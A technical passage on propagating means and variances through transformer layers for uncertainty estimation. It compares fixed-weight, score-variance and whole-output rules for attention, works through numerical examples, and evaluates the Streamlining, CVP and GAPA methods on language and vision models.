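Variance propagation needs a formula for each layer that computes the means and variances of the layer's outputs from those of its inputs. For the matrix multiplications that make up most of a transformer, this formula is short and needs only mild assumptions. Attention has no exact formula, but researchers have proposed two approximate rules. One leaves out uncertainty about which tokens matter, and the other can give a large variance to an output that cannot vary.

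### The rule for a linear layer

A linear layer computes $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. Take a single product $wx$, in which the weight and the input are independent and have means $\mu_w$ and $\mu_x$ and variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_x^2$. Its variance is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(wx) = (\mu_w^2+\sigma_w^2)(\mu_x^2+\sigma_x^2) - \mu_w^2\mu_x^2 = \mu_w^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\mu_x^2 + \sigma_w^2\sigma_x^2$$

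If the weight has mean 2 and variance 0.25, and the input has mean 3 and variance 1, the three terms are 4, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to a variance of 6.5. The largest term, 4, comes from the uncertain input, and the 2.25 comes from the uncertain weight.

Variances of independent terms add, so the rule for the whole layer is

$$\mu_{y_i} = \sum_j \mu_{W_{ij}}\mu_{x_j} + \mu_{b_i}, \qquad \sigma_{y_i}^2 = \sum_j \Big[\big(\mu_{W_{ij}}^2+\sigma_{W_{ij}}^2\big)\sigma_{x_j}^2 + \sigma_{W_{ij}}^2\mu_{x_j}^2\Big] + \sigma_{b_i}^2$$

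Wieczorek et al. and Li et al. both use this rule. It holds for distributions of any shape if the weights are independent of the inputs and the inputs are independent of each other.

A layer's weights are independent of its inputs if the posterior has a diagonal covariance, because the inputs depend only on the weights of earlier layers. GPT-2 is an exception at its last step, since it reuses the embedding table to compute the logits.

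The inputs are rarely independent of each other. Even if a layer's inputs are independent, its outputs share them and so have a covariance of

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_k, y_l) = \sum_j \mu_{W_{kj}}\,\mu_{W_{lj}}\,\sigma_{x_j}^2$$

Suppose two outputs both compute $x_1 + x_2$, with fixed weights and input variances of 1. Each output has a variance of 2, and their difference is always zero. If the next layer subtracts one from the other, a method that keeps only the variances will give the result a variance of 4.

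Li and colleagues also treat each product $wx$ as Gaussian, although the product of two Gaussians isn't Gaussian. They compared this approximation with simulations for a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The approximation worked well but missed some of the skew.

### Why attention scores are harder

An attention score $e_{ts} = q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}}$ multiplies a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$ by a key $k_s = W_K x_s$. If the keys were known, the score would be a linear function of the query, and the rule above would apply. But the queries and keys both come from the same uncertain activations. Substituting them gives

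$$e_{ts} = \frac{x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{attn}}}}$$

which is quadratic in the activations, as Wieczorek and colleagues point out.

The problem is easiest to see when a token attends to itself. Let its activation be a single number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the query and the key both equal $x$. The score is $x^2$, which has mean 1 and variance 2. Treating the query and key as independent gives mean 0 and variance 1, so both are wrong. For any two jointly Gaussian numbers with covariance $c$, the correct formulas are

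$$\mathbb{E}[qk] = \mu_q\mu_k + c, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(qk) = \mu_q^2\sigma_k^2 + \mu_k^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_q^2\sigma_k^2 + 2\mu_q\mu_k c + c^2$$

but a method with a diagonal covariance does not keep $c$.

The scores for one query are also correlated, because they are all computed from that query. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so an error that raises every score by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) gives a formula for the variance of softmax outputs in which the score variance appears only as $\sigma^2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between scores, so the output variance is zero when $r = 1$. The formula describes networks with random initial weights, but shared errors cancel in trained networks too.

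Softmax causes a further difficulty because it squeezes scores of any size into shares between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues note that the result is not close to Gaussian. Even the mean of a softmax applied to a Gaussian vector has no exact formula, according to Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*.

### Fixing the attention weights

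The approach of Li and colleagues avoids these problems by computing the attention weights $a_{ts}$ from the mean queries and keys and letting only the values vary. The output of a head is then a linear function of the values $v_s$:

$$\mu_{y_t} = \sum_s a_{ts}\,\mu_{v_s}, \qquad \sigma_{y_t}^2 = \sum_s a_{ts}^2\,\sigma_{v_s}^2$$

Under the fixed-weight rule, if the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and each value has a variance of 1, the output variance is the sum of the squared weights, 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

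Wieczorek and colleagues also use it, as does Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), which keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adds variance at the activation functions of chosen layers. The variance is larger for inputs further from the training examples. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) applies GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B.

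The rule discards any information the posterior contains about $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which make up half of the attention layer's parameters in GPT-2. Bergna and colleagues say that, under this assumption, the model "knows where to look" but is uncertain about what it finds there.

### Passing variance through the scores

Bergna and colleagues also derived a rule that lets the attention weights vary. The score-variance rule has three steps:

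1. Compute the variance of each score, treating queries and keys as independent:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_{ts}) = \frac{1}{d_{\text{attn}}}\sum_h \Big[\mu_{q_{th}}^2\sigma_{k_{sh}}^2 + \mu_{k_{sh}}^2\sigma_{q_{th}}^2 + \sigma_{q_{th}}^2\sigma_{k_{sh}}^2\Big]$$

2. Pass the variances through softmax with the delta method. When score $e_{ts}$ rises slightly, its own attention weight rises at the rate $a_{ts}(1-a_{ts})$, and every other weight $a_{tu}$ falls at the rate $a_{tu}a_{ts}$. Squaring these slopes gives

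$$\mathrm{Var}(a_{ts}) \approx a_{ts}^2\Big[(1-a_{ts})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_{ts}) + \sum_{u\neq s} a_{tu}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_{tu})\Big]$$

3. Combine the uncertain attention weights with the uncertain values, treating all of them as independent:

$$\sigma_{y_t}^2 = \sum_s \Big[\mathrm{Var}(a_{ts})\,\mu_{v_s}^2 + a_{ts}^2\,\sigma_{v_s}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a_{ts})\,\sigma_{v_s}^2\Big]$$

Bergna and colleagues chose the fixed-weight rule for their experiments, partly because it is much faster. They could not directly use FlashAttention, a program that computes attention without storing the full table of attention weights. In theory, a modified version could sum the squared weights as it runs, without added overhead.

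They also found that under the score-variance rule, variances could grow quickly with the number of layers. This may be because doubling the variance of every incoming activation quadruples the last term in step 1 and can increase the last term in step 3 eightfold. The formula in step 2 also has no upper limit, although a real attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4. Bergna and colleagues believe that keeping full covariances could solve the problem but would take too much computation.

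### A two-token example

Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose values are known exactly. The score of one is uncertain, $e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 4)$, and the score of the other is 0. The attention weights are $a = 1/(1+\exp(-e))$ and $1-a$. If the values are +1 and −1, the head's output is

$$y = a - (1-a) = \tanh(e/2)$$

Numerical integration gives this output a variance of 0.39. Its distribution has two peaks, near −0.96 and 0.96. The output always lies between −1 and 1, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put 11% of its probability outside that range.

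The fixed-weight rule gives a variance of 0, because the values are certain and the rule leaves out the uncertainty in the score. The slope of $a$ at $e=0$ is 1/4, so the score-variance rule gives each attention weight a variance of 4/16 = 0.25 and the output a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

That estimate is fairly close to the true value, but only because two errors partly cancel. The delta method overestimates the variance of each attention weight, giving 0.25 instead of 0.10. Treating the two weights as independent makes the estimate too small, because one weight always falls when the other rises, so their difference varies more than it would under independence. Correcting only this second error would raise the estimate to 1.

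If both values are +1, the errors no longer cancel. The output is $a + (1-a) = 1$ whatever the score, so its true variance is 0. The score-variance rule still gives 0.5 because it omits the constraint that attention weights sum to one.

Applying the delta method to the head's whole output, instead of to each attention weight separately, avoids this mistake. The slope of $y_t$ with respect to a score is $a_{ts}(v_s - y_t)$, so with independent scores

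$$\sigma_{y_t}^2 \approx \sum_s a_{ts}^2\,(\mu_{v_s}-\mu_{y_t})^2\,\mathrm{Var}(e_{ts}) + \sum_s a_{ts}^2\,\sigma_{v_s}^2$$

This whole-output rule needs no covariance matrix. The table compares it with the other two rules. In the last row, the score is uncertain and has a mean of −3, so the token usually gets little attention.

| Uncertain score | Values | True variance | Fixed-weight rule | Score-variance rule | Whole-output rule |
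|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$ | +1, −1 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$ | +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\mathcal{N}(0,4)$ | 4, 2 | 0.39 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| $\mathcal{N}(-3,4)$ | +1, −1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Adding 3 to both of the original values, +1 and −1, gives 4 and 2. This shifts the output by 3 and leaves its variance unchanged, but the score-variance rule now gives a variance ten times as large as before. Any component that all the values share will inflate the rule's estimate in this way.

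In the bottom row, both versions of the delta method give far too little variance. The softmax curve is nearly flat at −3, so its tangent there does not account for the chance that the score is close to zero or positive. The delta method can err in either direction, so no single scaling factor would correct both errors. It works well when the scores are only slightly uncertain. If the score variance in the top row were 0.25 instead of 4, the whole-output rule would give 0.063, and the true variance would be 0.056.

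### The average attention weight shifts too

Uncertain scores also change the mean of the attention weights. In the bottom row of the table, the fixed-weight rule gives the uncertain token a weight of 0.047, the softmax of its mean score. Averaged over the distribution of the score, the weight is 0.130, nearly three times as much. With a mean score of +3, the fixed-weight rule gives 0.953, and the average is lower, at 0.870. In this example, uncertainty moves the average weight towards an even split.

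Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, studied the upward shift in differentially private training, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training record. A common method adds Gaussian noise to the weights at every training step. The embedding of a rare token accumulates this noise but gets few useful updates. Ding and colleagues calculate that the embedding's effective error is inversely proportional to the token's frequency. Rare tokens that should get little attention then get too much, an effect they call "attention distraction".

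The correction carries means and variances through the layers to get a variance $\sigma_e^2$ for each attention score. The exponential of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ has mean $\exp(\mu + \sigma_e^2/2)$, so the correction divides each attention weight by $\exp(\sigma_e^2/2)$. It made private training more stable in tests on small transformers that predict the next item in a sequence of films or purchases.

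The correction has the same form as the penalty in *MedBayes-Lite*, except that its strength follows from the arithmetic. But it assumes that the token's attention weight stays small across nearly the whole distribution of the score. In the example with a mean of −3, the correction would divide the weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4, although the weight is only 2.7 times too large on average.

Noise added for privacy is unwanted, so it makes sense to remove its effect on the average. But in a Bayesian treatment the uncertainty comes from a posterior, and 0.130 is the correct average over the plausible weight settings, so a method should keep it.

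### Errors that tokens share

In a real layer, the values are uncertain and depend on each other, whereas so far we have treated them as known or independent. The effect of this difference grows with the length of the text.

Suppose a head attends equally to $n$ tokens, the value of each has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of values has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the output is

$$\sigma_y^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\big(n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big) = \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\Big)$$

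*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) uses the same sum over pairs of tokens to study transformers with random initial weights. With 1,000 tokens and $\sigma^2=1$, the output variance is 0.001 if the values are independent, 0.101 if their correlation is 0.1, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. The fixed-weight rule gives 0.001 in all three cases.

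Independence would be reasonable if each token's value had its own separate error, as with noise in different parts of a photograph. But a layer computes every token's value with the same matrix $W_V$. If the inputs are known and the entries of $W_V$ are independent with variance $\tau^2$, the covariance between the values of tokens $s$ and $u$ in any one dimension is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v_{s}, v_{u}) = \tau^2\, x_s^\top x_u$$

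Their correlation is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two input vectors. If the vectors point in similar directions, the errors in their values are almost the same, and averaging hardly reduces them. The learned offset $b_V$ in GPT-2's value computation adds the same number to every token's value, so all of its variance should reach the output, but the fixed-weight rule divides that variance by $n$ when attention is uniform.

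As a result, a longer prompt can make a model seem more certain than it is. With uniform attention, ten times as many tokens would shrink $W_V$'s contribution to the variance tenfold, even though the uncertainty in $W_V$ hasn't changed. The error is smaller when a head concentrates on a few tokens. For example, the squares of attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.82.

Ignoring correlations can also make the variance too large. If two values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2, but a method that assumes independence gives 2. Later layers may compute such differences when they compare tokens.

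For errors in $W_V$ itself, there is a simple solution. With fixed attention weights, the order of averaging and multiplying makes no difference to the output:

$$y_t = \sum_s a_{ts}\,(W_V x_s + b_V) = W_V\Big(\sum_s a_{ts}x_s\Big) + b_V$$

A method can therefore average the inputs first and then apply the linear-layer rule once. The errors in $W_V$ and $b_V$ then affect the average as a whole, as they should. This takes more computation because each head averages full-length input vectors instead of its own shorter value vectors. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 heads, the averaging step would take 12 times as many multiplications. The method also leaves out the errors that the inputs $x_s$ share from earlier layers.

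### Worst-case bounds

Research on robustness verification also passes uncertainty through attention, to check whether any small input change within a stated range could change a network's answer. Interval methods give each number a lower and an upper bound instead of a mean and a variance. For an attention weight, the lower bound combines the token's lowest possible score with the highest possible scores of all the others. In the two-token example, a score between −4 and 4 gives each attention weight a range from 0.018 to 0.982. With values of +1 and −1, the method gives the exact output range, from −0.964 to 0.964. With both values at +1, adding the bounds separately gives a range from 0.036 to 1.964, although the output is always 1. Interval bounds can therefore also be inaccurate because they ignore dependence, but the true output always lies inside them. Tighter methods express each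 bound as a linear function of the input, so that some shared errors can cancel. These guarantees do not show which outputs are likely, and a Gaussian posterior has no finite bounds to start from, so one would first have to cut off its tails.

### Possible repairs

One way to keep the important correlations is a low-rank covariance. It describes the errors in all the activations with a small number $r$ of shared sources, plus independent noise:

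$$x = \mu_x + Uz + \text{noise}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_r)$$

Each column of $U$ records how one source of uncertainty shifts every activation. A linear layer with known weights multiplies these columns by its matrix, and attention with fixed weights averages them across tokens just as it averages the values. A single column can represent an error that raises every token's value together.

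Wieczorek and colleagues suggest low-rank or block-structured covariances as future work that could improve accuracy with moderate extra computation. Bergna and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that too low a rank still lets variances compound, while a high enough rank makes the computation intractable again, but they give no measurements. Their doubt is plausible because every uncertain entry of a weight matrix is a separate source of error, and each value matrix in the smallest GPT-2 has about 590,000 entries.

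Jing and colleagues keep covariances between activations, and they linearise softmax using its full Jacobian (the slope of every output with respect to every input), so the outputs still sum to one. But they do this only in their small final network, after all the attention layers. Their linear approximation of softmax also assumes that the variance is small.

Better approximations of softmax could handle larger variances. For two tokens, softmax is a sigmoid function, and Mucsányi and colleagues use an existing approximation for the sigmoid of a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

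$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{\mu}{\kappa}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(a) \approx m(1-m)\Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big), \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\sigma^2}$$

With values of +1 and −1, this gives an output variance of 0.38 when the mean score is 0 and 0.17 when it is −3. The true variances are 0.39 and 0.14. The delta method is much less accurate in both cases.

Softmax reduces to a single sigmoid only when there are two tokens. Mucsányi and colleagues replace softmax with a function that applies a sigmoid or a similar curve to each logit separately, then divides each result by their sum. They approximate the average of this ratio by the ratio of the averages, which is exact if the sum does not vary. They developed the method for output layers and tested it on image classifiers. Using it in attention would change how the transformer computes attention weights, so an existing language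 model would need retraining.

A third option is to sample only the part that has no good formula. For each draw of the queries and keys, a method computes the attention weights exactly and then calculates the mean and variance of the output from the distribution of the values. If the values are independent of the draws, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t) = \mathbb{E}_a\big[a_t^\top C\, a_t\big] + \mathrm{Var}_a\big(a_t^\top \mu_v\big)$$

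where $a_t$ is the vector of attention weights and $C$ holds the variances of the tokens' values and the covariances between them. The average over draws in the first term covers uncertainty about the values, and the second term covers uncertainty about where to look. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) uses a closely related formula for infinitely wide transformers. It averages over random scores and keeps the covariances between tokens.

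In the two-token example, 30 draws would estimate the variance of 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.06. If both values were +1, the estimate would be exactly 0, because the attention weights sum to one in every draw. Drawing whole queries and keys instead of individual scores keeps the correlations between scores that share a query.

However, each draw repeats the largest computation in attention. Wieczorek and colleagues consider sampling practical for the output softmax, which acts on a single vector of logits, and contrast it with attention, where every head in every layer has a score for each pair of tokens. Sampling only the scores would still avoid repeating the feed-forward computation. But if each layer makes fresh draws, the method loses the connection between an error in one layer and its effects in the next. Using the same draw through all the layers would preserve that connection,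 but would amount to Monte Carlo sampling of the whole model again.

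## Does one-pass propagation work across a whole transformer?

One-pass propagation has improved selective prediction in transformers with up to 228 million parameters that classify images or answer questions about them. There is much less evidence for language models. In a test on GPT-2, the uncertainty began only in the last four of twelve blocks, and in a test on LLaMA-3.2-3B, every weight kept a single value rather than a distribution.

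Besides the rules for linear layers and attention, propagation needs rules for activation functions, residual additions and normalisation.

### Activation functions

GPT-2's feed-forward parts use GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The simplest rule for any such function $g$ is the delta method, which follows the tangent at the input's mean:

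$$\mu_y = g(\mu_x), \qquad \sigma_y^2 = g'(\mu_x)^2\,\sigma_x^2$$

The output's mean here does not depend on the input's variance. The alternative is to compute the true mean and variance of $g(x)$ for a Gaussian input. Wright, Nakahira and Moura derived the mean for GELU:

$$\mu_y = \mu_x\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_x^2}}\right) + \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_x^2}}\;\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_x^2}}\right)$$

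where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. An exact formula for the variance also exists.

For a Gaussian input with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the tangent gives an output mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25, while the exact values are 0.28 and 0.35. With the same variance and a mean of −1, the tangent gives an output variance of only 0.007, because the curve is almost flat there. The exact variance is 0.067, nearly ten times as large, because the input is sometimes positive, where GELU is much steeper. The "exact" rule is still an approximation inside a network, since the inputs to an activation function are not exactly Gaussian.

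### Residual additions

The two methods below that start from uncertain weights treat the terms of a residual addition $x + h(x)$ as independent and add their variances. But $h(x)$ depends on $x$, as the first section explained, so the total variance can be too small or too large.

Under this rule, a residual addition can never reduce the variance, even when a layer corrects an earlier error. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 such additions. If each increased the variance by a tenth, it would grow almost tenfold by the end, before counting the effects of other layers. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption potentially harmful and would like to relax it. Wieczorek and colleagues point to an exact rule for a branch with only one linear layer, but transformer branches are more complicated.

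### Normalisation

For a vector with $D$ entries and an average of $m(x)$, layer normalisation computes

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - m(x)}{\sqrt{s^2(x)+\epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Here $s^2(x)$ measures how much the entries differ from each other, which is separate from the uncertainty about each entry. The denominator depends on $x$, so the layer is not linear. Li and colleagues compute $s^2$ from the mean vector and then treat it as a known number. Wieczorek and colleagues use its expected value instead:

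$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] = s^2(\mu_x) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{D}\Big)\bar\sigma^2$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the entries. Independent errors push the entries apart, so the expected spread is larger than the spread of the means. If $s^2(\mu_x)$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ are both 1 and the vector is long, the expected value is about 2. The new rule then halves the output variance and shrinks the means by about 29%, compared with the older one.

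To check the rule, Wieczorek and colleagues generated vectors with means from a standard normal distribution and variances between 0 and 5, and compared the new and older rules with 4,000 random draws. The new rule stayed close to the draws. They write in the main text that the older rule underestimates the variance, but in the appendix they write that it overestimates it. The arithmetic supports the appendix, because with an average variance of 2.5 the older rule divides the variances by about 1 when it should divide by about 3.5.

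The new rule still assumes that errors in different entries are independent. If one error adds the same amount to every entry, subtracting the average removes it, so it should add nothing to the output variance. A method that keeps only a variance for each entry does not record which errors are shared, so it passes on nearly all of the variance from that error. A trained model may have many such shared errors, but the synthetic test had none.

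### Streamlining

Streamlining, the method of Li and colleagues, combines the tangent rule, the older normalisation rule and fixed attention weights. The means it computes are always the values the mean network would compute. The first uncertain layer receives the same input as in an ordinary pass, and a linear layer multiplies that input by the mean weights. The activation function, the attention weights and the normalisation use only means, and the residual addition adds two means. Li and colleagues point out that, for regression, Streamlining makes the same prediction as the mean network and only adds a variance.

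A true posterior predictive has no such constraint. With GELU, an uncertain input with a mean of 0 produces an average output above 0, and that shift would affect all later layers. Streamlining can change a classifier's answer only at the final step, where it uses the variances to turn logits into probabilities.

For the language experiments, Li and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 with a new classification layer that read the last token's vector. They fine-tuned the feed-forward layers of the last four blocks and fitted a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance to those layers. The token embeddings, the first eight blocks and all the attention matrices had single values rather than distributions. They used a validation set to choose one factor that rescaled the output variance.

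The three tasks were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) and MRPC (whether two sentences are equivalent). The comparison included 50-sample Monte Carlo and a globally linearised model, which replaces the whole network with a linear approximation in its weights, as Laplace-LoRA does.

| Method | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ NLL | WiC accuracy | WiC NLL | MRPC accuracy | MRPC NLL |
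|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 38.3% | 0.814 | 50.0% | 0.858 | 33.5% | 1.219 |
| Globally linearised | 69.8% | 0.650 | 61.1% | 0.730 | 71.0% | 0.660 |
| Streamlining | 64.1% | 0.684 | 50.0% | 0.719 | 66.5% | 0.629 |

Streamlining beat sampling, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but sampling was a very weak baseline. Its accuracies of 38.3% and 33.5% are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Most likely the Laplace posterior was too wide or the wrong shape, so random draws from it ruined the network. Streamlining avoids this by keeping the means at their trained values.

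Streamlining's own results were poor too. A model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has an NLL of 0.693. Streamlining did slightly better than that on BoolQ and worse on WiC. On both WiC and MRPC, the accuracies of Streamlining and sampling add up to exactly 100%, as they would if each method gave the same answer to every question and the two methods chose opposite answers.

The gap to the globally linearised model is puzzling because both methods start from the same mean logits, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. One possible cause is the approximation that converts logits to probabilities. A common version divides each logit by a number that grows with that logit's variance, which can reverse the order of two answers. For example, dividing an uncertain logit of 3 by 1.6 gives about 1.9, which ranks that answer below one with a logit of 2.5 and no variance.

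Results for an image transformer were better. With an IVON posterior over the attention layers of the last two blocks, Streamlining had an NLL of 0.468 and an ECE of 2.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.641 and 7.0% for 50 samples. But the paper describes fitting a variance factor only for Streamlining, so some of this gain may come from the fitting.

Li and colleagues also found better results with uncertain attention layers than with an uncertain final layer alone, and they credit this to treating more layers as Bayesian. But they had also fine-tuned those extra layers, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.5% to 88.0%, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the added uncertainty and how much from the extra training.

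Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Processing one image took 4.4 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for an ordinary pass and 191 for 50 samples from the Laplace posterior. Keeping covariances between the entries of each value vector raised the time to 14.7 milliseconds and barely changed accuracy or NLL. This test did not include covariances between different tokens.

### Calibrated Variance Propagation

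Wieczorek and colleagues replaced two of Streamlining's rules in their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP). It uses exact moments for activation functions and the expected spread for normalisation, so uncertainty now shifts the means as well. CVP still treats attention weights as fixed and the terms in residual additions as independent.

Errors in these rules build up from layer to layer. CVP corrects for this with a set of factors $\alpha_i$, each of which multiplies all the variances at one point in the network:

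1. Insert a factor before each activation function and normalisation layer, where the variance affects the mean, and another at the logits.
2. Hold the means and variances of the weights constant.
3. Adjust the factors to minimise NLL on a validation set, going through it ten times.
4. At test time, run one pass with these factors, draw samples from the resulting distribution over logits, and average the probabilities after the softmax.

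All the models had IVON posteriors. Three were image classifiers: a ResNet-50, a ViT-Base transformer with 86 million parameters and a transformer with 1.8 million. The other two, BEiT-3 and ViLT, are transformers that process text and images together. In VQAv2, a model answers questions about a picture, and in NLVR2, it judges whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs.

The table shows coverage at 0.5% risk, or at most one wrong answer in 200.

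| Model and task | Mean network | Four samples | Streamlining | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 8.5% | 14.0% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 13.8% | 17.3% |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 10.8% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 44.9% | 36.7% | 45.1% |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | 16.1% | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |

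CVP took 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as one pass, which is less time than four samples take. Its advantage over Streamlining is clear for ViLT, where the standard errors over five training runs were 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. On NLVR2 the standard errors were 2.6 and 2.2 points, so the gain of 6.4 points is less certain. AURC, which uses all levels of coverage, is steadier evidence for the advantage on NLVR2, where it was 5.66% with Streamlining and 5.24% with CVP.

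Monte Carlo is weak with only four samples. In the GPT-2 experiments of Shen and colleagues, averaging improved perplexity only with more than eight samples, and Li and colleagues found that an image transformer's results levelled off at about 50 samples. The tables therefore show that CVP works well for a method that takes two or three passes' worth of computing, but they don't show that it matches averaging over more samples from the posterior.

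Streamlining performed much like temperature scaling. Averaged over the six tests, both had an AURC of 6.39%, the same as the mean network, and Streamlining had an ECE of 3.1% compared with 3.0% for temperature scaling. Wieczorek and colleagues say the ranking didn't improve because the single factor rescales every variance equally. This is only part of the reason, because the variances differ between inputs and could have changed the ranking. For both models on VQAv2, Streamlining's results were almost identical to the mean network's, which suggests the variance reaching the output was too small to matter.

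Temperature scaling also had slightly lower ECE than CVP in two of the tests, with 1.21% against 1.27% on NLVR2 and 1.34% against 1.40% on ImageNet. On VQAv2, four samples gave better calibration than either method. For ViLT, ECE was 2.1% with four samples, 3.7% with CVP and 7.7% with temperature scaling. However, temperature scaling left coverage on NLVR2 at 8.5%. CVP therefore has a real advantage for deciding which questions to answer, but someone who needs only calibrated probabilities may have little reason to use it.

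### What the ablations show

Wieczorek and colleagues also removed parts of CVP in turn. The table gives averages over the six tests.

| Version | AURC | Coverage at 0.5% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CVP | 6.20% | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| With the older normalisation rule | 6.34% | 16.3% | 2.1% |
| With tangents for activation functions | 6.29% | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| With one factor, at the output | 6.48% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
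| With no factors | 6.46% | 17.2% | 4.1% |
| Streamlining | 6.39% | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Streamlining with per-layer factors | 6.35% | 15.6% | 2.9% |

The new rules and the per-layer factors depend on each other. With only one factor at the output, the new rules gave a worse AURC than Streamlining, and adding per-layer factors to Streamlining helped very little. A likely explanation is that in CVP an inaccurate variance also distorts the means, so the new rules make results worse unless something keeps the variances at a sensible size.

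The benefit of exact moments is less certain. Li and colleagues compared them with tangents in small image classifiers, and tangents had the lower NLL on all four datasets. Those classifiers had only a few layers, no attention, and a different posterior. CVP's result is more relevant to transformers, but it also depends on the fitted factors.

Some of those factors are extreme. For BEiT-3, the factor at the logits was above 100 on NLVR2 and below 0.1 on VQAv2. The training settings may explain part of the difference. Wieczorek and colleagues set $\lambda$, IVON's effective number of examples, to 100 million for NLVR2 and 500,000 for VQAv2. At the same curvature, the larger $\lambda$ makes the variances 200 times smaller, which a large factor could offset.

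Fitting adjusts the variances to improve the final predictions, but doesn't check whether the variances match the spread of real posterior samples. A factor can correct a faulty layer rule, a posterior of the wrong width or simple overconfidence, and the procedure can't distinguish these cases. The result may be a useful confidence score, but it no longer measures how much the training data left undetermined.

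Wieczorek and colleagues checked the rules on real activations by drawing 200 independent inputs from the means and variances that CVP had computed before each normalisation layer. The new rule was more accurate than the older one in every model. But the check tests one layer at a time and assumes that the incoming variances are right and the errors independent, so it cannot detect mistakes that have built up over earlier layers.

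### Uncertain activations with fixed weights

GAPA, Bergna and colleagues' method, computes variances from the distance between the current input and earlier ones, so it needs no posterior over the weights.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. Where someone has observed the function, the distribution is narrow, and it widens with distance from the observations. GAPA uses one for each unit in a chosen layer and sets its prior mean to the unit's ordinary activation function $g$. The method proceeds as follows:

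1. Run training text through the network and record the vectors $z$ that enter the chosen activation functions.
2. Group similar vectors with k-means clustering and keep only the centres of the groups.
3. For a new input, find the 50 nearest centres.
4. Compute each unit's variance from those centres:

$$\sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_z^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_z, \qquad k(z,z') = c^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

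5. Pass the variance through the remaining layers, using tangents for later activation functions and fixed attention weights.

$K$ contains the values of $k$ between the centres, $k_z$ contains those between the new input and each centre, and $\sigma_n^2$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The scale $c$ comes from the spread of the recorded inputs, and $\ell$ is the median distance between pairs of training inputs. The method does not use labels to choose either.

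With a single centre at distance $r$ and negligible $\sigma_n^2$, the formula becomes $c^2(1-e^{-r^2/\ell^2})$. The variance is zero at the centre, 22% of its maximum at $r=\ell/2$, 63% at $r=\ell$ and 98% at $r=2\ell$, and it barely increases beyond that.

The observations are values of $g$ itself, so they match the prior mean, and the mean of the process remains equal to $g$ everywhere. A classifier's mean logits therefore don't change.

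This also makes the uncertainty hard to interpret. Bergna and colleagues call it epistemic, but the activation function has a known value for every input. The unknown quantities are the weights, which GAPA treats as exact. Distance from the training data can still be a good practical sign of missing knowledge, because a network has usually learned less about distant inputs. But it is only a proxy, and GAPA gives a familiar kind of input a low variance even if the network learned something false about it.

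### The test on LLaMA

For LLaMA-3.2-3B, Bergna and colleagues recorded about 12 million vectors per chosen block from 96-token passages of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If each vector has 3,072 entries, the model's hidden size, that is about 37 billion numbers per block, over ten times the model's weight count. Clustering reduced the vectors to at most 100,000 centres, but they still name memory as GAPA's main limitation.

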